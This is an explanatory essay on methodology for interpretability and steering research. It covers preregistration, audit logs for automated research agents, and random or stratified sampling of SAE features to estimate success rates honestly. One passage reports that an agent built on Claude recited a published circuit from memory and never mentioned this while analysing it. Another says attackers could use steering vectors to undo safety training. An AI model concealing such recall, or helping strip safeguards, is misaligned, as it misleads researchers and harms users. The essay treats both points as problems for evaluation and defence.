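Psychologists have more experience with preregistration than interpretability researchers do. Vaccaro summarises a large replication project from 2015 in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did, with effects about half as large. Vaccaro also cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than studies that weren't preregistered. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting, but psychologists who choose to preregister may differ from those who don't. One of the comparisons also involves registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, so the researchers have less reason to hide a null result.

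Nobody seems to have made this comparison for interpretability, but several preregistered preprints report failures prominently. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, 7 of the original 14 predictions held, 4 failed and 3 gave split results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of SAE features in Gemma and found the reverse. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) adds a useful category, "unscoreable", for predictions where a check shows that the measurement or the intervention itself didn't work. The researchers may not later count these predictions as passes or failures. These examples show that some researchers publish their failed predictions, but they can't show how many others preregistered a study, had their predictions fail, and published nothing.

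### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

A researcher can download a model today, run her test, and write a "preregistration" tomorrow. Psychologists have a natural safeguard against this when they have yet to recruit their participants. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose an equivalent for studies that use language models to label data:

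1. Finish designing the analysis on current models.
2. Preregister it, with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible release.
4. Run the analysis on that model and report the result.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether tuned settings would still work after the change of model. In one task, a model judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Public chatbots didn't exist then, so they took the true share to be zero. In the other, a model compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so any large departure from 50% was false. They tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and generation settings) on 20 models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or to choose the second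 day at least 53% of the time.

On the next model released, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the review task and 32 of 44 failed in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and preregistered the experiment on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and 6 of the 7 hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

The diary results are less dramatic when compared with the base rate. Of the 184 usable results in that task, 44 (24%) reached the 53% bar. Configurations that reached it on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time, so finding a successful prompt on the old model gave a researcher almost no advantage on the new one, as the protocol was designed to ensure. But about a quarter of configurations would pass on any model, because the bar requires a shift of only three answers in a hundred. A conventional one-sided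 test at the 5% level would require 59%.

Waiting for a new model without committing to an analysis wouldn't give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to search could have found such a configuration. For the models in the study, the median wait for the next release would have been about ten days.

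This protocol only partly carries over to features. A researcher can reuse a prompt unchanged on the next model, but feature 12,000 in one model's SAE doesn't correspond to feature 12,000 in another's. For a future model, she can preregister the procedure that found her hedging feature rather than the feature itself, including how to train the SAE, which prompts to search with, how to select the feature, and which new prompts to test it on. Agarwal and colleagues did something close to this across existing models. Their formula for the sign direction works in any model with the same two tokens, although they had to find the layers again each time. The researcher would also have to wait longer, since the next model must have open weights and somebody may have to train SAEs for it.

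A failure to replicate on a new model would also mean something different in interpretability. Economists who use a model to label food diaries are studying the diaries, so a result that disappears with the next model probably came from the first model rather than the diaries. An interpretability researcher is studying the model, so if her method works in Llama and fails in Phi, her claim about Llama may still be true. She can test that claim with new prompts on Llama, and use other models to test whether the method generalises.

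### Objections

Steering experiments can cost almost nothing to run. In 2023 the economists Horton, Filippas and Manning saw little benefit in preregistering experiments that take 30 seconds and cost a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make preregistration more necessary, because nothing else limits the search for a favourable result. A researcher could still run the test privately and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro's template asks for the history of pilot tests, but a dishonest researcher can leave those out. A better defence is to test on prompts that don't exist when the researcher registers. Someone else could write them afterwards, or the researcher could generate them from a random seed set by a public lottery the following week.

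She could also register twenty plans and publish the one that passed. Thomas and colleagues point out that registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes plans public after an embargo.

A folder on the researcher's own computer offers neither protection. A git commit records whatever time her computer is set to, and she can rewrite the history later. Some teams publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This proves that the plan is the same one they hashed, but not when they wrote it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) discloses that only a private repository records when its plan was frozen. Uploading the plan to a public registry before the test would have provided an independent timestamp in a few minutes.

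Git can still keep honest researchers from opening their test data too early. For *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that predict fluid motion, the team wrote software that kept the test sets sealed until the plan was committed and unmodified, then allowed each set to be opened once. This would have prevented a slip like the one in Kelkar's study, where some test questions had already been used in tuning.

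A plan written in good faith can also be too vague to constrain the analysis. For example, "Steering will increase hedging relative to controls" doesn't specify the metric, the controls or the size of the increase. Thomas and colleagues suggest asking whether a third party could apply the rule without consulting the author. The surest way to meet this standard is to test the code that prints "pass" or "fail" on invented data, then register it. Researchers who don't want to rely on a single specification can register a grid of them, as Mahale did.

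Many interpretability researchers worry more about losing the freedom to explore. Preregistration did limit Agarwal and colleagues slightly on Gemma. According to the appendix, they accepted four near-misses because the layers they had committed to turned out not to be the best ones. But they were still free to investigate Phi as long as they labeled that work exploratory, and the explanation they found is arguably the most interesting part of the preprint. Preregistration would be premature for a researcher who is still looking for a hedging feature, and she can write a plan when she has something to test.

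If a company reports a steering result on a model whose weights it keeps private, outsiders can't repeat the intervention on new prompts. They could do so with an open model, regardless of when the study was preregistered. A public preregistration shows what the company promised to measure, but readers still have to trust the company's report of the result. An outside evaluator could hold the test prompts and watch the company run them, if the company cooperates.

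### Automated researchers and shared audits

Software agents can now do some of this research, and they make many attempts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one did. In each round the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. The team had it analyse every component three times. The agent made 6,382 calls to its experimental tools, about 14 per analysis.

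A person who ran 6,382 experiments would forget most of them, but the agent acts only through software, which can record every hypothesis, prompt and result, including the abandoned ones. This log would provide the number of tests, which is required for Bonferroni and the other corrections. The software could also keep the held-out prompts from the agent until it had committed to a plan. The log has to cover every run, though. Haklay and colleagues found that results varied substantially between runs of the same agent, so a researcher could launch it fifty times and publish a complete, accurate log of only the luckiest run.

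They also found that Claude could recite one of the circuits from memory, down to individual attention heads and their roles, although it never mentioned this during the analysis. An agent that preregisters a prediction about a published circuit may therefore be recalling the result, even if the registration date is genuine. The evaluation also compared only final explanations with published ones, so a careful investigation scored no better than a careless one that reached the same explanation.

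A log is useful only if somebody reads it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a shared platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms, negative results and partial results at any time, alongside ordinary peer review. Experts would turn the practices that work into guidelines, and the system would track which arguments each claim depends on. If a later team found that a steering vector did no better than one computed from shuffled labels, readers could see which other claims relied on that vector. This is a position paper with early examples, so it doesn't show that people would do the reviewing. The platform could still be useful, because a failed preregistered test of one feature in one small model rarely makes a paper, and researchers currently have few places to post it.

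## Would random sampling of features and examples show the true success rate?

When failed tests go unreported, readers see only the features that worked and can't tell how many others the researcher tried. If she instead chose thirty features at random, tested them all, and reported how many succeeded, readers would know both the number of successes and the number of tests. She can also randomly select the prompts, or the outputs that she prints.

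| What she draws at random | What it estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Features or concepts | How often the method works across features | Whether one particular feature works |
| Prompts | How often one intervention works | Whether other features would work |
| Outputs to print | What a typical steered answer looks like | How other features or prompts would behave |

A study can sample randomly at one level but not at another. For example, a held-out test of one frozen intervention samples prompts but provides no information about the features the researcher did not choose.

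### What thirty features can show

Suppose she draws 30 features at random from an SAE, steers with each one, and finds that 12 change the output as their labels predict. Her best estimate of the success rate across the whole SAE is 40%. Another draw would give a different number, so she also needs an interval. The exact 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{k=12}^{30}\binom{30}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{30-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{30}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{30-k}=0.025$$

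Her result implies a true rate of roughly 23% to 59%. If the rate were 23%, she would get 12 or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 59%, she would get 12 or fewer equally rarely. This range is wide, but it rules out both "nearly all features work" and "hardly any do". No number of chosen examples could rule out either.

| Features sampled | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
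| 30 | 12 | 23% to 59% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% to 50% |
| 300 | 120 | 34% to 46% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 37% to 43% |

The size of the SAE hardly affects how precisely a random sample estimates the success rate. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. A random sample of 300 would estimate its success rate as precisely as that of an SAE with 32,000 features.

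If every sampled feature works, the interval has a simple form. With a true failure rate $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that still fits the result:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. So 30 successes out of 30 imply a failure rate below about 10%, and 300 out of 300 imply one below about 1%.

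Running more prompts on the same features doesn't narrow the interval for features very much. Suppose she tests each of the 30 features on 20 prompts, and 12 features work on every prompt while the other 18 work on none. She has 240 successes in 600 outputs, and treating these as 600 independent trials gives an interval of 36% to 44%. But she sampled only 30 features, so the correct interval is still 23% to 59%. Real features fall between this extreme and full independence.

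A researcher can also lose the benefit of random sampling by selecting among the results afterwards. If 12 of 30 sampled features succeed, the success rate is 40%, but discarding ten of the failures because their labels look vague raises it to 60%. Excluding features with vague labels is fine if she does it before she sees the results and says which population remains. If she draws ten samples of 30 and reports the best one, a true rate of 40% will look like about 54% on average. Publishing the random seed in advance prevents this.

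### Printing outputs at random

Most papers have room for only a few steered answers. In the hedging example, a researcher who chooses which answers to print can often find a few convincing ones from a useless feature. If she instead prints three at random, and the judge passes 10% of that feature's outputs, the probability that all three pass is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand.

If a feature really works on half of all prompts, three random examples will all show it working only one time in eight. Random examples therefore look worse than chosen ones even when the claim is true, which is presumably one reason researchers seldom print them. A paper can reasonably print both if it labels them. Readers can also use the random examples to check the scoring, since they will notice if the judge counted "It reopens in May" as hedging.

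### Rare features

Suppose that 1% of an SAE's features concern deception and a researcher wants to know whether steering works on those. A random sample of 30 will contain none of them 74% of the time. She can instead use stratified sampling, which means dividing the features into groups (strata) and drawing a separate random sample from each. To estimate the rate for the whole SAE, she then weights each group's success rate $\hat p_h$ by its share of all features, $W_h$:

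$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

Here is an invented example with 30 features from each group.

| How often the feature is active | Share of the SAE | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Often | 10% | 24 of 30 |
| Sometimes | 30% | 15 of 30 |
| Rarely | 60% | 3 of 30 |

The weighted estimate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 29%, with a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 38%. Adding up the successes without weights gives 42 out of 90, or 47%, which is too high because rare features make up 60% of the SAE but only a third of the sample.

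A rate weighted by activity would be more useful than the 29% figure to someone who finds features by looking at what is active in ordinary text, because that person will mostly see the common ones. The researcher therefore has to say which population her success rate describes.

### Claims about one feature

A random sample of features can't refute a claim about one particular feature. Suppose 30 random features all fail. By the formula above, the success rate is probably below about 10%, but in an SAE with 32,000 features, up to about 3,000 could still work, and the hedging feature could be one of them. To test the hedging feature, the researcher has to steer with it on a random sample of prompts.

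The random sample should still affect how much evidence readers demand, because when few candidates are real, a larger share of the successes found by a search is false.

### A large sample of concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) has the largest sample of concepts, with 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labelled SAE features. For each concept, *AXBENCH* compared steering with the SAE feature, steering with vectors built from labelled examples, and asking for the concept in the prompt.

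To choose a steering strength without inflating the result, they generated answers to 10 instructions at 14 strengths for each concept and method, picked the strength that did best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. This removes the winner's curse from the average. But because they chose each strength using only five instructions, they will sometimes have picked a poor one, so the scores probably understate what careful tuning could achieve.

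A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\frac1c+\frac1i+\frac1f}$$

which is 0 if any part is 0. A steered model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets nothing.

The table averages the results over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a passage containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't.

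| Method | Detection | Steering score (0 to 2) | Wins against the SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |

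The last two rows support the earlier warning about correlations. Choosing the feature that best detects a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

An average of 0.165 is low, but it isn't a success rate. It could mean that 8% of answers got full marks and the rest got nothing, or that about 17% got a score of 1. The win rates are hard to read for a similar reason. Wu and colleagues count ties as half a win, so if both methods score 0 on many concepts, the rate will be close to 50% whichever is better. (Their text gives win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference in means, but the figures for the four layers average to the ones in the table.)

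The sample also consists of labelled features, so a failure could be due to the label rather than the feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs did poorly partly because Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to steer the instruction-tuned model with SAEs trained on the base model. For layer 20 of the larger model, they collected at most 16,000 concepts from an SAE with about 131,000 features. The results still show that a researcher who picks a labelled feature from these lists shouldn't expect it to steer well.

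### Fifty chosen behaviours

A broad sample can be useful without being random, but its average is harder to interpret. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, chose 50 behaviours of varied types and steered Llama 3.1 8B towards each with a difference-in-means vector at layer 15. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. They compared steering with prompting the same model to act out each behaviour.

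| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate or a doctor | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth type, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, for instance, but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

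An average over all 50 depends on how many of each type the researchers include. With these scores, a set of 40 personality traits and 10 public figures would average 83, and one with 10 traits and 40 figures would average 59. Neither is the true success rate of steering, because nobody has a list of all behaviours to sample from. The scores for each type are more informative, though the preprint ranks the types inconsistently. In an earlier section, Bas and Novak write that characters and formatting had the highest peak scores and that personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower.

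The rate also depends on what counts as success. Across all trials, steering reduced the relevance of answers to 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and reduced coherence from about 88 to 49.3. Many of the responses behind the score of 90.8 for personality may therefore have been answers that no user would want. Wu and colleagues' harmonic mean would have penalised such answers heavily. Bas and Novak also tried only one layer, and suggest that steering might work better at another layer for the behaviours where it did badly.

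### Sampling models

Testing a method on one model doesn't show whether it works on others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had tried these methods on only a few models.

Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating a word. The researcher adds it to the activations when the model processes a new word without examples. A task vector is the activation from a single prompt with examples, which the researcher patches in. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks and compared the accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model-task combinations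 that passed each threshold.

| Method | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are on the high side because they report the best results of a search. In the full search for function vectors, the team tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers, and kept the best score for each task. Even the rows for default settings and task vectors use the best layer. Each function-vector task had 50 test words, so some of the best scores must be partly due to luck. Even so, nearly half of the combinations fell short of 90%.

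The third method, DoLa, adjusts the model's output probabilities by comparing its last layer with an earlier one, rather than intervening on activations. The original researchers reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva's team tested ten models on TruthfulQA. In the strictest comparison, where only one answer is right, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia. It made no difference in five models and lowered accuracy in the other three. On a second test, Llama improved again, but Pythia got worse. Llama 7B, which belongs to the family the original researchers used, was the only model with a clear gain on both tests.

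The 36 models are popular open models that the team had the resources to run, so they aren't a random sample either. But the sample was broad enough to show that success in one model family poorly predicts success in another.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average over prompts can also hide how often an intervention fails. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine this systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as narcissism or preferring immediate rewards. They took a stratified sample from a larger collection, picking three datasets at random from each category of persona, and added several that earlier researchers had used.

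For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. The slope is positive if steering works as intended and negative if it pushes the model in the opposite direction.

In Llama 2 7B, slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The average can still be positive. If 55% of questions move by 3 logits in the right direction and 45% move by 1 logit in the wrong direction, the average is a gain of 1.2 logits. If a paper reported only that average and two examples from the 55%, readers would not know that the other 45% moved in the wrong direction.

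Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that the behaviour matched option A as often as option B, and "Yes" as often as "No". They had to break the results down by version to see that the resulting vectors still worked much better for some of these versions than for others, and that which version worked best changed from one dataset to the next.

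They also compared the Llama model with Qwen 1.5 14B and found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both, with a rank correlation of 0.769. They concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Da Silva's results seem to contradict this, but they come from other methods, and two models are a very small sample. The rank correlation could also be high even if steering worked much better overall in one model than in the other.

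*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, looks for a way to predict which datasets will fail. It reuses 36 of the same datasets and the same Llama model, so it isn't a fresh sample of behaviours. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs of examples and measured $P(\Delta m<0)$, the share of 500 new questions for which the change in the difference between the two logits, $\Delta m$, was in the wrong direction.

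Each training pair has its own difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Fewer questions moved the wrong way when the individual differences pointed in similar directions than when they pointed in many directions. This makes sense, because no single vector can represent widely varying differences. A researcher can measure how similar the directions are before steering, so she can find likely failures with little effort.

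Bas and Novak found that the distance between positive and negative examples didn't predict success, with a correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours. A sample of that size is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.32 to 0.24, so they can rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Braun measured whether the pairs agree in direction, which could matter even if distance does not.

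### Top examples and chosen counterexamples

Researchers often interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that this can give different interpretations depending on the dataset. The sentences from one dataset that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, or a direction combining several neurons, seemed to share a simple theme, but the top sentences from another dataset could suggest a different one. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the datasets, since each covers only a narrow slice of the sentences people could write.

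More top examples from the same dataset wouldn't have revealed the problem. A researcher would do better to take passages from several datasets and sample randomly at every activation level, including the weak ones.

Ronge and colleagues raise a similar worry about SAE labels, which describe what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the output. They reproduced basic steering in Llama 3.1 but found that it was fragile and depended on the layer, strength and context. In one example, a coffee feature was also active on "coffin".

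But they chose that example, just as Anthropic chose its successes. It proves that a label can mislead, but not whether this happens with 1% or 60% of the roughly one million features they could have examined. Anthropic's description of its features as "generally interpretable" is a claim about a rate, so selected cases from either side can't settle it.

Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition that would suit a random sample: a feature represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input, and if changing the feature changes the concept's role in the output. A researcher should run both tests on the same sampled features. If separate samples show that 70% pass the first test and 50% pass the second, the share that pass both could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that passing the first test is weak evidence that a feature will pass the second.

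### When one example is enough

Interpretability researchers can reply that they never claimed a success rate. In one of Anthropic's examples, as Ronge and colleagues describe it, the team asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. Without steering, the model's answer began with "Walk". When the team set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation, the model suggested walking across the bridge. This is enough to show that changing a feature can change what a large model writes, however many other features the team tried.

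The reply is right about claims of this kind. It doesn't cover everything that researchers conclude from their examples.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Steering can change this answer | One answer with steering and one without |
| Some feature makes this model hedge | One feature that works on a random sample of new prompts |
| SAE labels always describe what features do | One counterexample refutes it |
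| SAE labels are usually right | A random sample of features |
| Someone with access to the weights can make the model lie | One intervention that reliably does so |
| Steering will keep the model honest in use | A low failure rate on many prompts from real use, and a search for failures |

The second claim needs a rate even though it concerns only one feature. "Makes this model hedge" means the feature does so on most prompts, or at least far more often than chance, which a single answer about a bridge can't show.

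Anthropic's researchers have also used steering to check their labels by turning features up and down to see whether the output changed "in intuitive ways". To trust the labels in general, they need to know how often this check fails.

What an average success rate implies for safety depends on who is using steering. Bas and Novak raised a score for hallucination by over 60 points relative to prompting, and warn that an attacker could use such vectors to undo a model's safety training. An attacker can try thousands of vectors and keep the best, so a low average success rate offers little reassurance. For someone who relies on steering to prevent deception, however, the prompts that matter are the ones where it fails.

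By the rule above, showing that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 prompts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Even at the stricter limit, a model that answers a million questions a day could fail up to 100 times a day. Steering experiments commonly use 16 to 20 prompts, which is enough to show at best that the failure rate is below about 19% with 16 prompts or 15% with 20.

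These limits apply only to prompts like the ones in the sample. Hostile users choose their prompts, and a safeguard that works on 30,000 ordinary prompts may still fail every time on one written to defeat it. Evaluators therefore also have to search for failures deliberately, and in that search a single hand-picked prompt that gets past the safeguard is a useful result.
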